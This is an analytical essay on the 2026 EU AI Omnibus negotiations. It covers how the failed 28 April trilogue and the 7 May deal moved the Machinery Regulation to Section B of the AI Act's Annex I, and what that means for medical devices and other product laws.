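The doctors' federation and its allies raised the issue of medical devices again in CPME's *Open Joint Letter* (2026) on 15 July, a week after legislators signed the Omnibus.

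### Evidence that could settle the question

Most of this argument was about what the laws require, and there was little evidence of how well they work. Neither the 8 April letter nor the 5 May letter contains an example of a product that passed its assessment and then harmed someone because of its AI. The reply that unsafe products are already illegal has a similar weakness, because it does not show that assessors find the faults.

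Researchers could test this for medical devices before the AI Act applies. They could compare the accuracy of diagnostic software that notified bodies have already certified across different groups of patients. Large differences that neither the maker nor the assessor had noticed would make a strong case for the AI Act's data rules. If makers had usually found and corrected such differences under device law, the Act would add less protection than doctors expect.

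A similar test for machinery would try AI guards already on sale with different gloves, body shapes, clothing and lighting. Accident records could help too, but only if they showed whether the AI failed and why. In the forklift case that Ståhl and Romani describe, the driver has no such record. Accident evidence would therefore be best where the AI Act's logging rules, or equivalent rules in product law, were already in force.

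Transport will provide another kind of evidence now that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account. It will show how soon the Commission adopts binding rules for AI safety components, and whether those rules cover training data and bias as well as crashes. Machinery can also be compared with lifts, because the final deal moved machinery to Section B and left lifts in Section A. From August 2028, regulators could compare failures of the person detectors in robot arms with failures of those in lift doors. Because the machines differ and the deal also ordered new AI requirements for machinery, regulators could learn much about the two sections only if the difference in failures was large.

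## Why the talks broke down on 28 April

The negotiators had provisionally agreed on most of the Omnibus before they met on 28 April. At the first trilogue on 26 March, shortly after Parliament adopted its mandate, each institution set out its priorities, and the politicians asked their officials to work through the whole proposal. The officials reached the provisional agreement within three weeks. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament and EU Council agree on technical points of AI Omnibus*, which draws on a negotiating table of 15 April, they had agreed mainly on technical details and left the political questions to the politicians.

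Both sides also wanted to postpone the high-risk rules to the same dates. Conventus Law noted that this postponement, the best-known part of the Omnibus, did not stall the talks.

### What the ambassadors allowed

At a meeting on 1 April, within a week of the first trilogue, the Presidency found no support in the Council group that prepares simplification laws for moving the product laws to Section B of Annex I. It was also under pressure to finish, because the governments had told it in February that they wanted a quick agreement, in time for the August deadline.

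In its note of 17 April, *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, the Presidency asked the ambassadors which options they would accept. Option A was a package of five changes to reduce duplication. Option B added joint standards to the package, while option C added a clarification of which risks counted, particularly under machinery and radio law. Option D included that clarification and moved some product laws, such as the machinery law, to Section B.

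Coreper discussed the note on 22 April. The Council of the European Union's *Summary Record* (2026) says only that the ambassadors "prepared the forthcoming trilogue". In its note of 30 April, *Preparation for the trilogue*, the Presidency added that the ambassadors had given it some flexibility and set red lines.

Its offer to Parliament on 28 April shows roughly where those lines were. The offer contained the five changes from option A, the joint standards from option B, and a clause on radio interference that fits the description of option C. It left out only option D, which would have moved a law, so the ambassadors had apparently approved nearly everything else on the list.

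Table.Media reported the next day that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules on industrial AI and were deliberately heading for open conflict with Parliament. The conflict did follow, but the ambassadors had accepted some weakening by letting the Presidency offer a narrower high-risk category for AI in products. They did not discuss the Omnibus when they met again on 27 April, so the Presidency went into the next day's talks with the mandate of 22 April.

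### Fewer high-risk systems instead of a transfer

The Presidency could not move any product law, so it tried to reduce the number of AI systems affected by the dispute. AI that is not high-risk under Article 6(1) does not have to meet the high-risk requirements, whichever section lists the product. The Council could narrow that article to give some manufacturers as much relief as a transfer would have, while keeping the Act's structure.

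The Presidency could not narrow Article 6(1) very far either. It said its wording would not allow "any circumvention" of the high-risk classification. The robot arm's person detector would have remained subject to both laws, so the change would not have helped its maker, who had the strongest complaint about double regulation.

Other parts of the six-part offer could have helped that maker, but the most useful ones depended on standards or implementing acts that the Commission had not yet produced. Parliament had asked for a change that would take effect through the law itself. Apart from any tactical motives, members who doubted that the Commission would deliver in time could reasonably call the offer insufficient.

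### The session itself

The talks began at 1100 GMT, or 1 p.m. in Strasbourg, according to the Reuters report *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (Foo, 2026). They ended at 2 a.m., according to *AI Omnibus*, an article for the French news site Electron Libre (Szczepanski, 2026). By these times, the talks lasted closer to thirteen hours than the twelve given in most accounts.

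Besides Annex I, the negotiators had to settle the wording of the ban on AI that makes sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, the AI Office's powers over systems built on a company's own general-purpose model, how much extra time existing generative AI systems would get to start marking their output, and the deadline for each country to open a regulatory sandbox. These issues were secondary because the two sides differed over details and dates rather than the design of the Act. On marking, for example, Parliament wanted companies to comply by 2 November 2026 and the Council by 2 February 2027. A European source told Agence Europe that the positions on the remaining issues were "not that far apart".

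The ban on sexual images took more work than the others. Table.Media named it and industrial AI as the two main points of contention. But by 30 April the negotiators had a preliminary agreement on a new text, and the Presidency listed only one open question, the definition of intimate parts. They still had to decide, for instance, whether the ban should cover buttocks only when fully exposed. A question like that seems very unlikely to have prevented a deal if they had agreed on Annex I.

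On Annex I, the Presidency described "a brief moment" when Parliament seemed "on the verge of accepting" its offer, before Parliament's team finally said it was not enough. The Presidency was not neutral. It called its offer "very generous" twice in the same note, and it had a reason to suggest that a deal was close because it was asking the ambassadors for permission to offer more.

Still, one of Parliament's own negotiators gave a compatible account. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Pirate Party member who represented the Greens/EFA group for the civil liberties committee, wrote in the group's statement *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* that "we showed openness, as the Council did". At least part of Parliament's team seems to have been ready to settle that night, and the Presidency may have mistaken their willingness for the whole team's.

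### Who stopped the talks

The participants disagree about who proposed the postponement. The Presidency wrote that Parliament proposed it and asked for another trilogue. According to Greens/EFA, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen proposed a two-week pause after "the EPP rapporteur [Arba Kokalari] had been delaying for hours". The group accused Virkkunen of failing to act as an honest broker.

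Both accounts could be true. Virkkunen may have suggested a pause during the night, and Parliament's team may then have adopted the idea and put it to the Council. The Greens said that the EPP and Virkkunen found a majority in Parliament for the delay, which fits that sequence. The Presidency would have had little reason to mention an informal suggestion if Parliament's team later made the formal request.

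Even if the Greens are right about Virkkunen, that would not show she supported the transfer. Casovan reports that the Commission and the Council both opposed it. A mediator may suggest a pause simply because tired negotiators are making no progress. The Commission also had good reason to want the Omnibus finished, since it had itself proposed postponing the high-risk rules. But the Greens' suspicion is easy to understand, because a pause suited the side that was holding out for a better offer, and Virkkunen belongs to the same political family as Kokalari.

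It is also unclear who caused the deadlock. People with direct knowledge of the negotiations told Foo that "some countries and some lawmakers" were to blame for insisting that industries with their own safety rules be exempt. But the Presidency had found that almost every government opposed an exemption.

The sources most likely meant Germany, perhaps together with a few sympathetic governments that would not support it openly. On 28 April, the Presidency spoke for all the governments and had instructions to refuse a transfer, so a country that wanted the exemption could affect the session only indirectly, by encouraging members of Parliament to hold out or by giving them hope that the Council would change its position. The direct clash was between most of the Council and the part of Parliament that insisted on moving at least some laws.

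On 29 April each side blamed the other. A Cypriot official told Reuters that it "was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament". Table.Media reported that Parliament criticised the Council for being unwilling to compromise. Kokalari told reporters that the negotiators needed more time and still meant to finish before the high-risk rules took effect. Laura Caroli, the former adviser who had warned against the transfer months earlier, feared that the delay would end up "torpedoing the AI Omnibus" and also damage the work on standards. She still saw "a small window to fix this" (Bracy).

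### How much the mandates explain

The session could not end in a deal that moved a product law because the Council's red lines left the Presidency without authority to offer one. The Presidency could hardly convene 27 ambassadors at one in the morning to ask for that authority. If Parliament's team would accept nothing less than a partial transfer, the talks had to stop so that the Presidency could consult the governments again.

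Parliament's negotiators also had a binding mandate, but mandates in a trilogue are starting positions, and they could accept less than the plenary had voted for if they expected a majority to approve the result. Szczepanski describes an end to double compliance as a red line for the members. That was a looser demand than emptying Section A, since the Council could in principle have met it by removing duplicated requirements one at a time.

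There are also signs that Parliament's team had already lowered its demand. On 17 April the Presidency described Parliament's proposal as a transfer of all the laws in Section A, but by 30 April it described a demand to transfer "all or some" of them. The Presidency did not explain the change, and it may only have wanted to cover every possibility. But if Parliament's team had indicated that it would accept a smaller transfer, the two sides were arguing over whether to move a few laws or none, and were closer than their public positions suggested.

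The mandates therefore explain why there was no deal that included a transfer, but not why Parliament turned down the deal that was available. That decision depended on who controlled Parliament's negotiating team.

### A divided team and another possible majority

McNamara had doubts about the clause that he and Kokalari had to present to the Council, and the shadow rapporteurs were also split. The Greens wanted to accept the Council's approach, while Benifei, of the Social Democrats, sought a compromise.

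A team divided like this would often settle on what its middle members could accept, but the EPP can form a majority with the groups to its right in the Parliament elected in 2024. It could therefore reject the Council's offer without the support of the Social Democrats or the Greens, and could hope to pass a later deal without them. Casovan reports that observers were asking whether an "alternative majority" might pass the changes before August.

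The Greens claimed that the EPP had already used this option on 28 April, by finding "a far right majority" for the postponement. Parliament does not publish votes taken inside a negotiating team, so the claim cannot be checked against a record. But in the group's own statement, Gregorová blamed the EPP "and part of Renew" for putting industry's wishes first, and Svenja Hahn of Renew had campaigned for the transfer six days before the talks. If some liberals supported the postponement, the EPP may not have needed every group to its right, and "far right majority" leaves out some of the people responsible.

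The alternative majority gave the EPP more power inside Parliament than over the Council. A vote in Strasbourg could not force the governments to move any law, since any text still needed their approval. But the alternative majority meant that members who were ready to accept the Presidency's offer could not do so on Parliament's behalf. Of the explanations for the refusal, this one best fits the reported events of the evening, including the brief moment when a deal seemed near.

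### The part Germany played

The German government had campaigned publicly in the days before the talks. On 19 April, Merz told the Hannover Messe that lawmakers in Brussels had planned the AI rules years ago without foreseeing how widely industry would use AI. According to heise online's *Chancellor Merz*, he promised to free industrial AI from the rules, but only "if possible". ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, had been complaining about double regulation for some time.

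Germany's digital minister was more direct the next day. In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, Wildberger (2026) said at the same fair that the Council's proposal did not go far enough, and called for an end to double requirements for high-risk AI, especially in industries that already have their own rules. Ministers rarely criticise the Council's common position in public while the Presidency is negotiating from it. Two days later the ambassadors met to revise that position, and Germany failed to persuade them to move any law.

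Merz's party had lost in the Council but could still hope for more from Parliament, where its members sit in the EPP group. heise online's *Blockade in Brussels*, relying on a Politico report, identifies the EPP's demands, which Merz shared, as a sticking point. The Greens claimed that the EPP had stalled the talks on orders from Merz and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen.

They gave no evidence of any orders, and the timing makes the stronger versions of this story less likely. Kokalari, Voss and Hahn had all proposed the transfer well before the German government seems to have taken up the idea, so Parliament's demand did not originate in Berlin. The German government was also not entirely united, since The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* (2026) reported that Merz was diverging from his coalition partner.

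German support probably gave negotiators in Parliament who wanted the exemption reason to think that the Council's refusal on 22 April was not final. If the EU's largest economy had agreed with the other governments, they would have had little reason to expect the Council to move. But the German chancellor and digital minister had both said publicly that the rules were too strict. The Presidency had also already listed a transfer of the machinery law in writing as an option.

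### Why waiting favoured Parliament

The August deadline put more pressure on the defenders of Section A than on its opponents. Without a new law, the high-risk rules would apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The law firm Linklaters notes that they would not apply to AI in products until a year later.

A bank with a credit-scoring system therefore needed the Omnibus within three months, while a maker of robot arms could wait another year for better terms. The governments wanted to help the bank, and the longer the talks lasted, the harder it would be for them to refuse a concession to the robot maker.

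Parliament was under pressure too, since it could gain from a short delay but not from the collapse of the Omnibus. Without a deal, many manufacturers would have had new duties from August as users of Annex III systems, because they use AI to screen job applicants. The EPP had also promised business a simpler AI Act and would have found it awkward to explain letting the old deadline take effect. Above all, a complete failure would have left machinery in Section A, where its makers did not want it.

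The calendar left room for only a short delay. The session of 28 April was the last the institutions had scheduled. The news site The Next Web reported in *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) that a deal still had to pass a vote in Parliament, win the Council's endorsement and appear in the EU's Official Journal before 2 August. Casovan added that Ireland would take over the Presidency from Cyprus at the end of June, which could have changed the course of the talks again.

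The negotiators apparently ended the session without agreeing on a new date. Heise online, again relying on Politico, reported an indefinite postponement, while Foo's sources expected the next round in about two weeks. By 30 April, the institutions had scheduled it for 6 May. Such a quick return to talks suggests that nobody intended to abandon the Omnibus.

No negotiator is on record as saying they delayed to win concessions, but the Council's behaviour up to then gave Parliament's team reason to expect more. The Council's mandate of 13 March had not addressed the transfer. By 17 April the Presidency was proposing five changes to reduce duplication, and on 28 April it offered six.

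On 30 April it went back to the ambassadors with further options. One would have widened the search for duplication beyond the high-risk requirements to Articles 17 to 25, which set out the duties of providers and other companies in the supply chain. The last was to move the machinery law to Section B, which the ambassadors had refused to authorise eight days earlier.

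## What was agreed on 7 May 2026 and what followed

The deal of 7 May moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B and left the other eleven product laws in Section A. Toys and medical devices therefore remain directly subject to the AI Act's requirements, although some press reports described them as exempt. The negotiators took most of the deal from options the Presidency had sent to the ambassadors a week earlier.

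### Four options and a second night

In its note of 30 April, the Presidency asked the ambassadors how far they would go beyond the offer that Parliament had refused:

- Option A repeated the six-part offer without changes.
- Option B gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt the acts that would switch off duplicated requirements, and let those acts cover quality management.
- Option C kept the deadline and extended the acts to Articles 17 to 25, which also deal with record-keeping, corrective action, importers and distributors.
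- Option D moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

The Presidency drafted legal wording for options B and C but not for option D. It also left unclear whether option D would add to the six-part offer or replace it. Parliament got most of the offer, with the deadline and wider range of option C, and also the transfer in option D. The negotiators also obliged the Commission to write AI requirements into machinery law and replaced the Presidency's implementing acts with delegated acts.

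On 22 April almost every government had opposed moving any law. In the week after the failed session, France and Italy came to support Germany's position, and the Council softened its mandate to allow a limited transfer. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, attributes the change mainly to Germany. She writes that Merz disregarded his Social Democratic coalition partner and lobbied the Commission and other governments directly. The negotiators reached agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May.

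Caroli had opposed the transfer, and some of her account is inference rather than first-hand reporting. But it fits what DigitalEurope wrote in early April, when it counted the French and Italian economy ministries among those open to the idea. Germany, France and Italy are the EU's three most populous countries, and with one more government they could have blocked the Omnibus in the Council. They probably would not have, because they wanted it to pass, but the Presidency could not disregard all three as easily as it had disregarded Germany.

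According to Caroli, the Commission had also begun to soften its position. Spain and Denmark therefore could not count on it to object formally, which would have let either country block the transfer alone.

### The machinery exemption

Legislators deleted the machinery entry from Section A of Annex I to the AI Act and added the Machinery Regulation at the end of Section B. In a recital to the adopted Omnibus, they explained that applying both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation to machinery "might lead to overlaps", although they also kept the Presidency's recital denying any duplication.

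The more important change is in the Machinery Regulation itself. An addition to Article 8 requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the regulation's list of essential requirements. Those acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules begin to apply to AI in the remaining Section A products.

This is much firmer than the arrangement for cars, where the Commission can choose when to write the rules. For machinery, it must write them by a fixed date, and they must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. The Council's April warning that a transfer would leave whole sectors largely exempt for the foreseeable future does not fit what legislators adopted, unless the Commission fails to meet these requirements.

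The new machinery rules must also cover more of the AI Act than Parliament's twelve articles would have. Besides the high-risk requirements, the delegated acts must reflect the relevant parts of four further articles, on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Parliament's articles would have made the requirements part of machinery law without any further act, so a robot maker would have known its duties earlier.

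The list that the Commission must amend sets out how manufacturers should design and build a machine. Some of the extra duties will be hard to fit into it, because running a quality management system and reporting accidents are tasks for a company. The Commission can probably find wording that works, but a manufacturer might argue that a power to add design requirements does not cover these duties.

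In practice, the Commission has less than two years to adopt a machinery act. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to it, and either can extend that by another two months. To leave room for the full four months, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the beginning of April 2028, and companies that design machines years ahead will want it well before then. If the Commission is late, the Omnibus does not restore the AI Act's requirements for machinery in the meantime.

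Legislators dealt better with the gap in standards. Under a new paragraph in Article 20 of the Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI that meets standards written for the AI Act will also be presumed to comply with machinery law, until standards or common specifications on AI exist under machinery law. The wording does not make clear whether manufacturers could still rely on the AI Act standards for everything else if the first machinery standard on AI covered only logging, for example.

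### What changes for the robot arm

The robot arm's person detector is still high-risk, on the same conditions as before. From August 2028 its maker should have to satisfy one law instead of two, with one definition of a substantial change and one set of authorities. A notified body will not need a designation under the AI Act to assess the detector. The new list of codes that such bodies use to apply for designation leaves out machinery, which was number one, so its product codes start at number two.

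The maker will still have to do most of the work, including checking its training data, keeping logs and stating how accurate the detector is, because the Commission must carry those requirements over. But the factory will no longer have its own duties under the AI Act, and the Commission cannot restore them by adding requirements for machines.

The transfer may also cost robot makers some advantages that they would have had in Section A:

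- Makers of Section A products can test high-risk AI in real-world conditions under a procedure in the AI Act itself. For Section B products, that depends on whether a member state chooses to set up a framework for such tests.
- A robot maker loses the AI Act's permission to use sensitive personal data for correcting bias, so it may need another legal ground for using data on disability to check whether its detector misses wheelchair users.
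- The grace period for models already on the market limits only the AI Act, so older robot models may have to meet the new machinery requirements unless the Commission writes a similar exception.

None of these is likely to make a robot maker want the law moved back to Section A, but the last could be expensive for a company that sells the same model for many years.

### The mechanism for the other eleven laws

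For the laws that stayed in Section A, legislators adopted the Council's alternative to a transfer. The new Article 2(13) keeps the April test of equivalent protection and adds option C's deadline and wider range.

The wider range helps the maker of the software that looks for tumours in lung scans, because the Commission could now decide that a quality system under medical-device law meets all or part of the AI Act's quality-system requirement. It might do the same for the requirements on accuracy and some of the documentation, but the rules on training data and automatic logging would still apply.

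The mechanism does not cover monitoring after sale or incident reporting, even though medical-device law has detailed rules on both. This exclusion matters less because the 2024 Act already lets manufacturers include the monitoring it requires in an existing plan and limits what device makers must report separately.

Legislators gave no reason in the recitals for replacing implementing acts with delegated acts, but there is a good legal one. Under the EU treaties, delegated acts supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, while implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying it. Deciding which requirements a manufacturer may skip changes the content of the law, so delegated acts suit it better. Parliament also had a political reason to want the change, because it can veto delegated acts. It had given up the transfer of eleven laws in return for a promise that the Commission would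 remove duplication, and a veto gave it some control over how the Commission did so.

The change from implementing acts to delegated acts may have come late. IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, an early report on the deal, still mentions implementing acts for the other sectors, but the negotiating table from the evening of 8 May already has delegated acts. IAPP also listed connected cars among the products that the mechanism would help, but the mechanism covers only Section A, and cars are in Section B.

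Parliament can now reject an act that removes too much protection, but it cannot make the Commission remove more duplication. The Omnibus also sets no minimum for how much the Commission must remove, so an act that limited two or three requirements for one kind of product might be enough to meet the deadline.

Parliament and the Council have three months to object to these acts, and can extend that to six. If the Commission adopts one on the last permitted day, the maker of the tumour software may not know which requirements it can skip until February 2028, six months before they start to apply.

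### What survived from the rest of the offer

Four of the other five parts of the April offer became law, three of them nearly word for word. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining procedures by 1 August 2027. That is one day before its deadline for the acts on overlaps, so it will have to explain how to combine the two sets of rules while still deciding which apply. It must also request joint standards for all of Annex I, including machinery. Manufacturers of Section A products keep whatever choice of conformity assessment their product law gives them.

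Legislators dropped the clarification that a provider need not identify risks its system manifestly does not pose. The Presidency had given safety components of machinery as its example, so the clause may have seemed less useful once machinery was exempted. Makers of lifts and pressure equipment, who could still have used it, will have to rely on the general rule that providers need only identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks.

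Legislators kept the narrower definition of a safety component, with two changes. They removed the clause that made the AI Act's definition the only one that counts for classification. They also widened the exception for products that need an outside assessment only because of risks such as radio interference. The April version of the exception did not apply if there were cybersecurity risks. Under the adopted version, only health and safety risks count, so a connected product that needs outside assessment purely for cybersecurity reasons no longer meets the second condition for high-risk status.

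This exception also helps the maker of a robot arm with a wireless connection, because the arm may fall under both the machinery law in Section B and the radio law in Section A. If authorities apply the exception to each law separately, the radio law should not normally bring the arm's detector back under the AI Act's direct requirements. But legislators did not specify what happens when one machine falls under a law in each section, and it would be sensible for the guidelines to cover this.

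The Commission's proposal to make an audit of the provider's quality management system part of the conformity assessment also became law. This is a new check for companies in Section A whose own product law requires no such audit. It adds little for the tumour software, since its notified body already audits such a system.

Notified bodies designated under a Section A law must now apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the Omnibus entering into force, that is, by late January 2028. According to figures DigitalEurope gave in April, fewer than half of the notified bodies for medical devices had planned to seek that designation. If the others do not apply, device makers could face a shortage of assessors just before the rules begin.

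### Who got what they wanted

| Demand | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move all twelve product laws to Section B | Parliament | One law moved |
| Move industrial products to Section B | Germany | Machinery moved, but lifts and pressure equipment stayed |
| Move at least machinery | VDMA | Met |
| Treat AI as a safety component only if the product needs it to comply with safety law | Parliament | Not met |
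| Exclude convenience and efficiency functions | Parliament | Met, unless a failure would endanger health and safety |
| Count compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act as compliance with the AI Act's cybersecurity rules | Parliament | Met, though that law already provided for it |
| Keep a common framework for AI in products | Most governments | Kept for eleven of the twelve laws |
| Keep medical devices under the AI Act | Doctors' and hospitals' federations | Met for now |
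| Make no change to Annex I | Consumer and digital rights groups | Not met |

The Council won easily by number of laws, but the result is closer by economic weight, because machinery was the sector that mattered most to Germany and the one example the Presidency kept using. The Council also kept the principle that a product leaves Section A only if equivalent AI requirements replace the Act's. Parliament had accepted much of that principle in its twelve articles, so the two sides were closer on it than their public statements suggested.

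Kokalari of the EPP said the deal made the AI rules "more workable in practice", according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal May 2026* (2026). McNamara of Renew, who had doubted the transfer, was due to present the result with her at a press conference that morning. The same wiki quotes van Sparrentak of the Greens praising the new ban on sexual-image apps.

Caroli sees a bargain behind that praise. In her view, Parliament's minority left used its influence on the ban and let the right concentrate on its industrial demands. The left expected the Commission and the governments to stop the transfer, a plan that nearly failed when Merz intervened. Her interpretation would explain why Parliament pressed so hard for a clause that many of its own negotiators disliked. She judged the outcome "reasonably balanced".

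Industry was pleased but wanted more. The German digital association Bitkom, in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), welcomed an end to double testing and documentation for machinery and asked legislators to extend the same approach to medical devices and radio equipment. According to the wiki, DigitalEurope called the deal a "missed opportunity" for medical technology, where it said 95% of companies are small firms or start-ups. The law firm Linklaters, in *Omnibus agreement*, welcomed the change for machinery but thought the negotiators had weakened already modest proposals.

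Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that consumer advocates feared weaker protection. The most detailed complaint came in August from the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani, who wrote that legislators had left AI safeguards for machinery unsettled for two years and that the Machinery Regulation contained nothing equivalent. They also argued that the interim rule on standards cannot fill the gap, because a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one.

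They are right that no AI Act standard can restore a requirement that the delegated act leaves out. But the limbo takes away no protection that workers already had, since the AI Act's rules for products had not begun to apply. The Machinery Regulation also already has some rules on self-evolving safety systems. Their practical demand is a good response to the risk to workers, which is a late or weak delegated act. They want the Commission to finish well before the deadline and to publish a timetable showing how it will carry over each safeguard.

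### From the deal to December 2026

The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). Parliament adopted it on 16 June in the form the negotiators had agreed, so the Council's secretariat could recommend it to the governments without further talks. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, just before the old August deadline.

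KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a notice from a German body for occupational safety and standards, described the machinery amendment as presented at short notice and long contentious. Legislators agreed on it without an impact assessment, so the Commission has to work out much of the detail afterwards.

Ståhl and Romani reported in August that the Commission had started preparing the machinery requirements, but that nobody yet knew precisely how each AI Act requirement would appear in them. The guidelines on combining procedures and the acts on overlaps are not due until August 2027.

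Standards are still the slowest part, and CEN and CENELEC also missed the extended deadline of August 2025 for delivering them. *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for Parliament's research service, reports that the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI came out in October 2026. It covers quality management, as did the draft that Denmark, Slovenia and Spain had cited in defence of a common framework. The other standards were still in development. If they arrive by 2028, the interim rule will let robot makers use them too.

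### The separate reform of medical-device law

Medical devices could still be moved to Section B, as machinery was. In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving the two medical-device laws there as part of a separate revision of those laws, and the Omnibus did not settle that proposal. Unless it becomes law, AI in medical devices will have to meet the AI Act's requirements from 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also gives this date for devices and toys.

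The machinery deal makes it easier to argue for transferring devices too. Legislators have now accepted that a law built on the New Legislative Framework can take over the AI Act's requirements. Parliament already voted for moving devices in its March mandate. Governments were almost unanimously opposed in April, but that was in the Omnibus talks, and some may judge a transfer differently when it comes with a full revision of device law.

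Opponents can also use the machinery deal as a precedent to demand that any transfer of devices come with a duty to write equivalent AI requirements and a date by which those must apply. For the skin-cancer software that works less well on dark skin, that duty would matter more than the section in which the law is listed, because it would determine whether the maker still has to look for the fault.

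The two projects also interfere with each other. By August 2027 the Commission must specify which AI Act requirements can be dropped for products covered by the Section A laws, and medical devices are the most obvious candidates. If the devices then moved to Section B, those decisions would no longer apply to them. Meanwhile, device makers have to prepare for the AI Act without knowing whether it will still apply to them directly.
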